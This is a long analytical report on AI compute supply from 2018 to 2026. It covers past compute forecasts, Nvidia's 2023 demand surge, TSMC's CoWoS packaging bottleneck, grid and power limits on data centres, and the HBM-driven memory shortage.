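Google had its own engineers and software, and enough computing work to keep its TPUs in use. TPUs are now a large business. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google develop them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. A company prepared to spend years on it could therefore stop depending on Nvidia. But Google had no chip factories, so it still needed another company to manufacture the TPUs.

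### What forecasters counted from 2018 to 2022

In an analysis for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez estimated the number of operations in each well-known training run. For AlexNet, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and passes, which gave 470 million billion. As a check, they multiplied the speed of the two gaming cards by the training time, assuming the cards did useful work a third of the time, and got 500 million billion. Repeating this for later systems gave the doubling time of 3.4 months and a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018.

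"AI and Compute" named two limits on future growth. Cost would restrict the number of chips in a training run, and physics would restrict the efficiency of each chip. The paper estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, compared this with the world's hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". The gap in dollars was large, but growing from $5 million to $1 trillion takes fewer than 18 doublings, or about five years at 3.4 months per doubling. Cheaper computing would have lengthened this somewhat. The comparison also assumes that all the money spent on phones and office computers could buy AI chips instead.

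Their note did mention inference, which already used most of the computing power devoted to neural networks. They saw its chips as a reserve that companies could use for training. They didn't discuss what would happen if inference grew quickly at the same time.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years if a project could cost at most 1 per cent of American GDP. Growth slowed much sooner, according to the online analysis *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings.

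The most influential forecast of the period was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, from 2020. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth enormously. Estimates based on the human brain and on evolution, called biological anchors, gave the amount of computing this might take. The supply side of the model was a product of three terms:

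*effective computing = spending on one training run × operations per dollar × improvement in algorithms*

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. After that, it would grow about as fast as the economy. Cotra also assumed that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years. The model doesn't include factory output, and the price doesn't depend on how many chips a company buys, so a buyer with twice the money always gets twice the computing immediately.

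For a single run in 2025 this was a reasonable simplification. Cotra's figures imply about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would occupy roughly 116,000 H100s for 100 days. Nvidia was preparing to ship more than 400,000 a quarter by late 2023. Cotra projected spending of about $100 billion by 2040. If each chip cost the same, that would mean a hundred times as many chips, and factory capacity would matter a great deal. It could also matter much earlier if many companies wanted large numbers of chips in the same year, which a model of one training run can't represent.

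Cotra warned that the hardware figures were the part of the report most likely to be wrong. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra on the chip industry's own cost forecasts, saying that Cotra had "neither read any of this literature nor interviewed any hardware experts". Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was close on spending and on price per operation. The serious error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year when Cotra had assumed about 30. Leaving out chip factories therefore did little damage to the forecast of AI timelines, but it made the model useless for predicting a chip shortage, which Cotra had never tried to do.

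Other forecasters worked within the same framework. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series, the researcher Lennart Heim divides hardware progress into better chips and cheaper chips, and expects prices to keep falling even if the technology stalls. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 31 or 32 experienced forecasters answered the relevant questions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. They discussed rare materials and a war over Taiwan as reasons prices might rise. One team suggested there might be too little demand for more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* again followed Cotra and set its ceiling in money, at $233 billion.

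### The study that counted chips

In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser took a different approach in CSET's *AI and Compute*. They estimated how many AI chips existed and asked when the OpenAI trend would use them all. Their steps were simple:

1. The industry shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was 15 per cent, or about 75 million a year.
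2. Data centres provided 37 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assigned them 37 per cent of its chips, or 28 million.
3. Nvidia had about 80 per cent of the data-centre market, so the total was about 35 million a year.

If the trend continued, a single model finished in December 2025 would need all of these chips for three years. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that the second step overstates supply, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming cards. The overstatement was large, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the financial year ending January 2022 was $10.6 billion, or about $380 for each of 28 million chips, when an A100 cost around $10,000.

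They were right that the error would hardly matter if demand kept doubling every 3.4 months, because a tenfold error in supply would then move the date by only a year. But their own study recognised that growth had already slowed, and with slower growth the same error moves the date further. The error also affected their conclusion that chip supply looked like a minor obstacle. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion weights would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, which was only 0.2 per cent of annual supply. If supply was ten times smaller, one such model would need more than 2 per cent of it, and several companies might want one.

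Lohn and Musser came closer than the other forecasters to modelling a physical limit, but they treated annual output as a single number instead of dividing it into wafers, packaging and memory. Their study therefore couldn't show which part would run out or how long an expansion would take.

### The GPU shortages of 2017 to 2021

People who tried to buy a graphics card in those years knew that GPUs could run short. In 2017 people began buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid computer owners for doing repetitive calculations. By early 2018, some cards sold for twice their list price. Then cryptocurrency prices collapsed, and in November Nvidia told investors that retailers had too many unsold cards.

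The same thing happened again on a larger scale during the pandemic, when people stuck at home bought gaming computers and mining became profitable again. Lohn and Musser cite GPU prices of two or three times retail as evidence that computing for AI might get more expensive.

Those prices were a poor guide to the supply of AI chips, because gaming cards and AI chips no longer shared many parts. Nvidia's main gaming cards of 2020 used ordinary graphics memory and packaging, and processors made by Samsung. The A100 used HBM, CoWoS packaging and a processor made by TSMC. Gaming cards could therefore be scarce while A100s were plentiful, and spare gaming cards in 2022 were no sign that the parts for AI chips would be easy to get.

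Both shortages also ended when demand fell, so observers came to expect that the next one would too. In August 2022 Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue would be $6.7 billion, down from its forecast of $8.1 billion, and that it would take charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory. In September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. In November Nvidia took another $702 million charge, mainly because of weak data-centre demand in China. By January 2023 its inventory was worth about $5.2 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and a chip company in that position doesn't normally order a big increase in production.

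### The demand shock of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the end of January. Other companies hurried to train competing models, and all of them needed chips both for training and for serving users. Nvidia's quarterly results show that the rise in demand was hard to predict from its earlier sales.

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue ($ billion) | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) |
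|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| July 2022 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| October 2022 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| January 2023 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| April 2023 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| July 2023 | 2.5 | 10.3 |

On 24 May 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected a little over $7 billion. Nvidia's share price rose 24 per cent the next day, and revenue for the quarter turned out to be $13.5 billion. Data-centre revenue had been flat for the previous year, so extrapolating it would have missed the jump.

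Market analysts who already believed in an AI boom also underestimated demand for GPUs. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) describes a forecast from March 2023 that assumed companies would build 40 to 60 large models over the next one to two years, adding $10 billion to $15 billion to GPU demand. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by more than $32 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024, though this includes networking equipment. Bajarin attributes the miss to inference, because the forecasters had counted the models that companies would build but not how much people would use them. Google's engineers had worried about demand from inference ten years earlier.

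*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reported in July that the H100 would be sold out until early 2024, and that OpenAI could not release models that handled images or longer documents because it had too few GPUs. UBS analysts later estimated that the wait for an H100 in late 2023 was 8 to 11 months. When Amazon introduced machines with eight H100s in July 2023, it charged $98 an hour for each machine, or about $12 per GPU. Specialist cloud companies charged as little as $2 per GPU-hour to customers who committed for years. Part of the difference was a premium for renting without a long commitment.

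### Nvidia's position and the limit on production

Packaging capacity limited the supply of H100s in July 2023, and HBM was also tight. It was natural to blame Nvidia's dominance for the shortage, since everyone was waiting for its product. But if Nvidia had given away the H100's design that month, any company could have ordered the chip from TSMC, and TSMC still could have finished almost no more of them. Plentiful packaging and memory would have shortened the queue, but most customers would still have depended on CUDA.

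Buying from a competitor didn't avoid the limit either. AMD's MI300 and Google's TPUs needed the same kind of packaging and memory. Even Intel, which has its own factories, had TSMC make and package its Habana AI chips, as Patel and colleagues point out. A rival's chip could add to the total supply of computing only if it did more computing with the same amount of packaging and memory; otherwise, a company that switched was taking them from another buyer.

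Nvidia's dominance did affect who got the chips and what they paid. It also gave the American government a convenient product to restrict, as it had done in October 2022. But it was a poor guide to how many chips the industry could make, because the shortage was in packaging and there were plenty of processors. Sales of phones and PCs were so weak that TSMC was using less than 70 per cent of its 5-nanometre capacity, and Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers. Nvidia ordered them well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them, almost finished, until it had the capacity to package them.

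## Packaging and electric power, 2023 to 2025

Packaging limited the supply of H100s in 2023. TSMC then increased its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years, and by then many of the companies buying its customers' chips were short of electricity. Forecasters had underestimated how fast packaging capacity would grow, but they had underestimated demand by even more, so packaging stayed scarce despite the expansion.

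### How CoWoS joins a processor to its memory

An H100 has seven pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base. Patel and colleagues describe a processor of 814 square millimetres in the middle, with six positions for HBM around it. In the main version, five positions hold memory and the sixth holds a blank piece that keeps the package rigid. The base is called an interposer, and it is a thin sheet of silicon with wiring but no transistors. The name chip-on-wafer-on-substrate describes the order of assembly:

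1. TSMC etches narrow holes into a new wafer, fills them with copper and prints fine wiring on top. This wafer will supply the interposers for many packages.
2. Machines place tested processors and HBM stacks face down on the wafer and solder them to it through thousands of tiny bumps.
3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin and grinds down the back of the wafer until it is about 100 micrometres thick and the copper shows through.
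4. It adds larger solder bumps to the back and cuts the wafer into separate units.
5. It mounts each unit on a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board.

The interposer is necessary because HBM gets its speed from a very large number of wires. Each stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines, while a standard DDR5 memory module has 64. The H100's five stacks therefore have 5,120 lines, which carry 3.35 trillion bytes a second at about 5.2 billion bits a second per line. A DDR5 module running at a similar speed per line carries about 45 billion bytes a second, so it would take 75 modules to match one H100.

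Ordinary circuit boards have no room for so many wires. One side of an HBM stack is about 11 millimetres long, which leaves about 11 micrometres for each of the 1,024 lines, including the gap beside it. A typical board needs around 200 micrometres per line, so it could fit 55 lines in a layer and would need 19 layers to connect a single stack. Good package substrates have much finer lines, but their solder joints and the connections between their layers are too big for the thousands of contacts under each stack. On silicon, TSMC can print lines less than a micrometre wide. The wires are also only millimetres long, so sending each bit takes less energy.

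An interposer has to be bigger than everything on it, and the H100's processor alone nearly fills the 858 square millimetres that a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC therefore prints each interposer in several adjoining exposures and lines up the wires where they meet.

### The packaging forecast of August 2023

In April 2023 TSMC expected its revenue to fall that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, mentioned a recent increase in AI demand in the *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), mainly because it helped to use up excess stock. Wei also said that spring, as quoted by Patel and colleagues, that a customer had phoned within the past two days to ask for much more CoWoS capacity, and that TSMC was still evaluating the request.

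By July the shortage was obvious. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei confirmed that packaging was the limit. TSMC would double its CoWoS capacity in 2024, and he expected the shortage to ease "probably towards the end of next year".

A month later an industry forecast, which Bajarin describes without naming its publisher, estimated capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month. It predicted that capacity would grow slowly and that CoWoS had little chance of remaining a serious bottleneck after 2024. The table compares the forecast with the year-end estimates that Epoch AI later took from the trade publications SemiWiki and TrendForce.

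| Period | Forecast of August 2023 (wafers a month) | Later estimate for the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15,000 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | 20,000 to 25,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 25,000 to 30,000 | 65,000 to 75,000 |

Bajarin measures the error differently, by comparing the 2023 forecast with a January 2025 forecast that TSMC would exceed 80,000 wafers a month by the last quarter of that year. On that basis, the 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2. But the January 2025 forecast was itself probably too high, and Bajarin warns that a new forecast shows only that expectations have changed.

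TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers, so its statements can confirm only the rate of growth. In October 2024 it said capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). Starting from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers, two doublings give 52,000 to 64,000 by the end of 2025. That is somewhat below the later estimates and well below 80,000, but still about twice what the August 2023 forecasters expected.

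The size of the error also depends on whether "2025" means the whole year or its end. Epoch AI calculates that TSMC had packaging capacity of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for the chips produced in 2025, or about 50,000 a month. This is 1.6 to 2.1 times the forecast, so it is fairer to call the error twofold than threefold.

The forecasters made a larger mistake about demand. They thought that 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month would be enough to end the shortage, but in 2025 four companies used more than 90 per cent of a supply nearly twice as large. If the forecasters had been wrong only about supply, there would have been a glut. Some evidence against their supply figures was already public. In June 2023 TSMC had opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, in northern Taiwan, with enough cleanroom space for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, according to Patel and colleagues. The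 space was mostly empty and TSMC meant to use it for other kinds of packaging too, so it didn't guarantee that much CoWoS, but it did show that a lack of cleanroom space wouldn't limit TSMC to 30,000 wafers a month.

### Measuring AI's share of CoWoS

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show the four big designers' share of CoWoS falling from 99 to about 84 per cent during 2025, which is consistent with the figure of over 90 per cent for the whole year. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each company sold, mostly by dividing revenue by average price, and for Nvidia and AMD it adds the chips and parts that went into inventory. It converts the chips into CoWoS wafers using the size of each package and the share of packages that fail, then divides by TSMC's estimated capacity about eight weeks before the chips shipped. It assumes that capacity rises in a straight line between year-end estimates.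 Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with random values from plausible ranges and reports the median.

The share depends heavily on the capacity estimate. If TSMC finished 2025 at 65,000 wafers a month instead of 70,000, the share rises from 84 per cent to about 90, and at 75,000 it falls to 78. The fall from 99 per cent is larger than either of these differences, so packaging probably became less tight. But a share of supply doesn't measure how many more packages customers would have bought. A company that uses 84 per cent of the capacity may still want twice as much if TSMC has promised the rest to another customer.

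### Why packaging grew quickly and stayed scarce

TSMC could expand packaging faster than wafer production because packaging is a simpler process. The wiring on an interposer is coarser than the wiring on a modern processor, so TSMC can print it with older lithography machines instead of EUV. In 2026, when suppliers were busy, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). A new wafer factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

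TSMC also found ways to avoid building from scratch. Besides the space at Zhunan, it had underused lines for packaging smartphone processors. Patel and colleagues point out that some machines on those lines could do CoWoS steps such as plating, grinding and moulding. In August 2024 TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux to convert into a packaging plant. The expansion was also cheap compared with wafer production. In 2026 TSMC planned to spend 70 to 80 per cent of its capital budget on advanced wafer production, and 10 to 20 per cent on packaging, testing, masks and some smaller items.

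Yet the expected date of relief kept moving later. In 2024, Wei expected shortages to continue into 2025 and possibly ease somewhat in 2026, according to Longport's *TSMC Conference Call*. In April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* predicted that the severe shortage would ease slightly by 2027. That July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

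One reason is that packages got bigger, so each wafer yielded fewer of them. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If an interposer covers twice the area of a single lithography exposure, at most 41 fit on a wafer, ignoring the waste around the curved edge. AMD's MI300 uses an interposer of about 3.5 exposures, which reduces the maximum to 23. TSMC was already developing an interposer of six exposures, which would reduce it to 13. Going from two exposures to six therefore takes three times the wafer capacity to make the same number of packages. The bigger packages contain more computing power, so the computing power produced per wafer doesn't fall in proportion to the number of packages.

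TSMC also has little left to gain from improving yields. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that fewer than 2 per cent of packages fail, so nearly all further growth has to come from new lines. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates that TSMC's capacity will reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, eight to ten times what it was three years earlier, and reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. The article still forecasts that packaging will be a significant bottleneck through at least 2028.

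Analysts disagree about how serious the shortage was in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing". But it notes reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of CoWoS. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed reports that TSMC might raise the price by up to 20 per cent, which TSMC had not confirmed. These accounts are compatible if packaging and wafers were about equally scarce. In 2023 finished wafers piled up waiting for packaging, but by late 2026 TSMC had no spare wafers.

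The shortage also gave customers a reason to try substitutes. Intel's advanced packaging, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges into the substrate where two dies meet, so it doesn't need one large interposer under the whole package. By November 2025 some cloud companies were considering it for their own very large chips, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025). The packaging companies SPIL and Amkor also took on work that TSMC couldn't handle. Wei welcomed a newer form of EMIB in July 2026 because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, which customers can still buy from it if they package their chips elsewhere. If these alternatives work at scale, TSMC's packaging will become less of a chokepoint even if packaging is still scarce worldwide.

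### Why electricity became the most cited limit

More packaged chips meant more demand for power. If each of the roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers used for the chips of 2025 carried 15 packages, and each package drew a kilowatt, the packages would need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Cooling, networking and host processors would add to that. CNAS concludes that power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025.

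The shortage was often in the equipment between power stations and data centres. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the utility Dominion Energy told developers in part of Loudoun County, Virginia, that it might be unable to connect new data centres until 2026. The area had the world's largest cluster of data centres, and its transmission lines couldn't carry enough power. By 2024 Dominion warned that the biggest new sites could wait up to seven years for a connection. Before connecting a large customer, a utility has to study the effect on the grid and often build new lines and substations. The five-year wait for new generators is separate, but a data centre can face both delays if the region has no power to spare.

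Substations need transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level a site can use. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2024 that buyers waited an average of about 120 weeks for a transformer, up from about 50 in 2021. The wait for some large ones was four years.

Companies that wanted to generate their own electricity had to queue for gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large ones. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines, or about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

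Some buildings with enough power were still unsuitable because AI equipment had become so dense. Bajarin cites a July 2024 forecast that the average server rack would draw 40 kilowatts by 2030, but Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks already drew 120 to 142 kilowatts by 2025 or 2026. Bajarin notes that these are the most advanced systems, not averages, so the forecast may not have been as wrong as it looks. Still, anyone who wanted Nvidia's best chips needed a building that could handle them. Air can't carry away that much heat from a rack, so operators had to pipe liquid to the chips. They also had to install heavier wiring and stronger floors. Higher density doesn't by itself increase a site's total consumption, since the same 100 megawatts can supply 2,500 racks at 40 kilowatts each or 833 at 120 kilowatts.

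### How builders got around the grid

Elon Musk's company xAI avoided much of the wait by generating power on site. In 2024 it took over an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and by its own account had 100,000 H100s running 122 days later. The local grid could supply only a small part of the electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and added batteries to smooth sudden changes in demand. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines, totaling about 420 megawatts. Residents objected to the air pollution. The county health department had not yet issued a permit for the turbines, and in July it approved 15 of them.

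Other companies looked for sites that already had a connection. Bitcoin miners had many such sites, since mining takes a lot of electricity. In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to provide about 200 megawatts to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Core Scientific still had to rebuild its halls, because AI servers need better cooling, networks and backup power than mining machines do.

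Nuclear power got more attention but supplied little extra electricity in these years. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to restart in 2028. Amazon bought a data centre campus next to a nuclear plant that was already running in the same state. But in November 2024 federal regulators rejected a plan to let the plant send more power directly to the campus, partly over concerns about the effect on other customers.

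A cheaper option is to use less power at the few times the grid is strained. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of their capacity is idle for the rest of the year. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 per cent of their annual consumption at peak times. That August, Google signed agreements with two utilities to reduce its AI computing at their request. The Duke estimate covers generating capacity but not the capacity of the lines to any given site, so it is less useful for places like Loudoun County.

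AI companies could afford these workarounds because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A chip that needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $980. Rented out at $2 an hour, the same chip earns about $17,500. Even if running its own turbines doubled a company's electricity bill, the company would lose more by leaving the chip switched off for a month or two. In 2023, by contrast, a chip designer couldn't get around the packaging shortage at any price, because no other supplier had many suitable production lines.

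### The return to chips

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's main problem was a lack of power and finished buildings, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. Yet HBM was limiting the number of AI chips in the same quarter. Both can be true, because companies don't pool their resources. The amount of computing that the industry can run is a sum over companies:

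*working capacity = sum, over all companies, of the smaller of (chips owned, chips that the company can power)*

Suppose one company has 100,000 chips and power for 60,000, while another has 60,000 chips and power for 100,000. Together they have enough power for all 160,000 chips, but only 120,000 are running. The first company complains about electricity and the second about chips. They can reduce the mismatch by renting space or computing from each other, but contracts and construction take time. Counting complaints therefore shows which problem is widespread, but not which input is scarcest for the industry as a whole.

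In early 2026 the complaints turned to chips and memory. CNAS quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in February, "Right now, again, it's chips." In March OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the bottleneck was memory and had been power in the past. In January Wei had told investors that TSMC had asked cloud companies about their electricity and had also looked into supplies of turbines, racks and cooling systems. He summed up the findings as "so far, so good" (TSMC 2026).

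Cloud companies had a reason to give TSMC that answer, since they wanted it to build more factories. Wei seems to have understood this. In July 2026 he joked that every customer told the truth about its demand, but that all the truths added together were not the truth. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, but that also doesn't show whether chips or electricity were short. An H100 for rent is already installed and powered, so a shortage of either would raise its price.

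Refused orders are better evidence, because they show that companies wanted more chips than they could get. CNAS cites reports that Nvidia and Broadcom asked TSMC for more manufacturing capacity and were turned down, and that Google couldn't secure enough to meet its 2026 production target. A company would have had little reason to ask for more if it expected its chips to sit in a warehouse. But electricity still limited some sites and companies, and fear of a power shortage can also make companies order too few chips. TSMC continued to treat power as a risk. By July 2026 it was checking the location, construction and racks of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage.

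## Memory, 2023 to 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) overtook packaging as the main limit on AI chip production during 2025, and within months ordinary memory was scarce too. Memory makers had cut investment in 2023, while they were losing money, so they had few new factories ready when demand rose. Memory revenue will probably more than quadruple in 2026, although forecasters had expected the market to recover and then level off.

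### How HBM works

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. In most computers the memory chips sit side by side on a card, some distance from the processor. An HBM stack has up to 16 DRAM dies on top of one another, right beside the processor, with thousands of vertical wires running through them. Manufacturers make it in four steps:

1. They produce DRAM wafers in a memory factory, leaving room on each die for the vertical wires.
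2. They add copper wires in the same way as TSMC does for an interposer, and grind each wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre.
3. They cut out the dies and bond eight or more of them on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.
4. They seal the stack in resin, test it and send it to TSMC or another packaging company.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares six generations of HBM. The bandwidth of a stack rose from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 with HBM4 in 2026, partly because HBM4 has twice as many data lines as earlier versions. TSMC makes the base die for SK Hynix's HBM4, so some of the memory now also depends on TSMC's wafers.

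A company that makes HBM can't sell it to Nvidia until the memory passes Nvidia's tests. Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, didn't pass until 2025, so for most of 2024 and 2025 Nvidia relied mainly on SK Hynix and Micron for the HBM in its best chips.

### Why memory limits the speed of AI

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. It has to fetch them again for the next token because the processor can hold only a tiny part of the model. Reading a prompt takes less fetching because the chip can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times per fetch. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, reports that the model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as much data per operation when it generates text as when it reads a prompt.

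The slower of the two jobs, fetching and arithmetic, sets the pace:

*time per token = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)*

An H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all 70 gigabytes from memory to produce each token. It reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in all, which take 0.14 milliseconds at a million billion operations a second. The chip can therefore write at most 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

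Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once. The chip fetches a weight once and uses it for every user's next token, so about 150 users could share each fetch before arithmetic became the limit. But the chip must also store and fetch a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache. If that takes 2.5 gigabytes for a long conversation, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for only four users' caches beside the model. The H200 has the same processor but 141 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 4.8 trillion bytes a second. It could serve 28 users and write more than five times as many tokens a second in total. The gap is smaller in practice, because operators usually spread a model over several chips.

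This imbalance was visible long before the shortage. Ma and Patterson note that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Reasoning models then made the imbalance worse, because they write out long chains of thought before they answer and so generate more tokens per question. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the speed of such accelerators now depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

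The substitutes for HBM are poor so far. Ma and Patterson write that Cerebras and Groq built chips with all the memory on the processor itself, but had to add external DRAM when language models outgrew it. They are more hopeful about high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory that phones use for storage. One stack could hold roughly ten times as much as a stack of HBM and be read at a similar speed. But flash wears out if a chip writes to it constantly, so it could hold a model's weights, while the key-value cache would still need some HBM.

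### Why HBM uses up ordinary memory

A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, as CNAS reports. Micron's figure, in a summary by S&P Global (2026), is more than three times, and the ratio rises with each generation. Three things contribute to it:

*wafer ratio = relative die area ÷ (relative yield of good dies × share of stacks that survive assembly)*

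Micron said in 2023 that an HBM die was about twice as large as a standard die of the same capacity. The vertical wires take up space, and so do the extra circuits that move data quickly. The losses in assembly depend on the height of the stack, because one bad layer ruins all the others. If each layer has a 98 per cent chance of bonding properly, about 78 per cent of 12-layer stacks work. Suppose HBM wafers also yield 85 per cent as many good dies as ordinary ones. The ratio is then 2 ÷ (0.85 × 0.78), or 3.0. With 16 layers it rises to almost 3.3. (The two yields are invented, but they show how a doubling in area becomes a tripling in wafers.)

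A memory maker that moves 20 of every 100 wafers to HBM at this ratio loses 20 units of ordinary memory and gains fewer than seven of HBM. Its total output falls by 13 per cent, even though its factories process as many wafers as before.

HBM production had almost no spare capacity, but memory makers could convert some of the DRAM wafers used for phones and computers to HBM. While AI was a small customer, this had little effect on other buyers. By 2026 AI accounted for most DRAM demand, according to CNAS. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts data centres' share of all memory output in 2026 at roughly 70 per cent.

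### The slump of 2023

Memory makers were losing a lot of money when the AI boom began. Their customers had stocked up during the pandemic and then stopped buying. Inventories stood at 31 weeks in the first quarter of 2023, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Worldwide memory sales fell from about $130 billion in 2022 to $92 billion in 2023. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won that year, and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, or about $11 billion.

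SK Hynix announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Micron made deep cuts too. Samsung did not announce a production cut until April 2023. CNAS finds that the big memory makers' capital spending was lower in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. The companies had good reason to be cautious, because repeated gluts had reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

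Samsung's announcement came less than seven weeks before Nvidia's surprise forecast of May 2023. But HBM brought in only about 8 per cent of DRAM revenue that year, so even very fast growth did little for companies losing money on everything else. A factory begun in 2023 might have been producing memory by 2025 or 2026.

### How the shortage spread

Micron said in March 2024 that it had sold all its HBM for that year and most of it for 2025, and SK Hynix said much the same in May. Spot prices for ordinary DRAM didn't begin to rise sharply until May 2025, according to TechInsights. Anybody who knew the wafer ratio therefore had about a year to work out how sold-out HBM would affect phones and computers.

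The amount of memory per chip was rising along with the number of chips. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200, so a designer that doubled both its output and the memory per chip needed four times as much HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up around two-thirds of their component costs.

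When new American export controls closed off the Chinese market for HBM in early 2025, the four American designers took up the supply almost immediately, so it did not loosen. Samsung had sent an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone. Epoch AI's quarterly shares are rough, and in about 5 per cent of its simulations for the whole of 2025 the four designers used more HBM than the total supply. But memory makers' order books also showed a shortage, with Micron finishing the allocation of its entire 2026 output in the last quarter of 2025.

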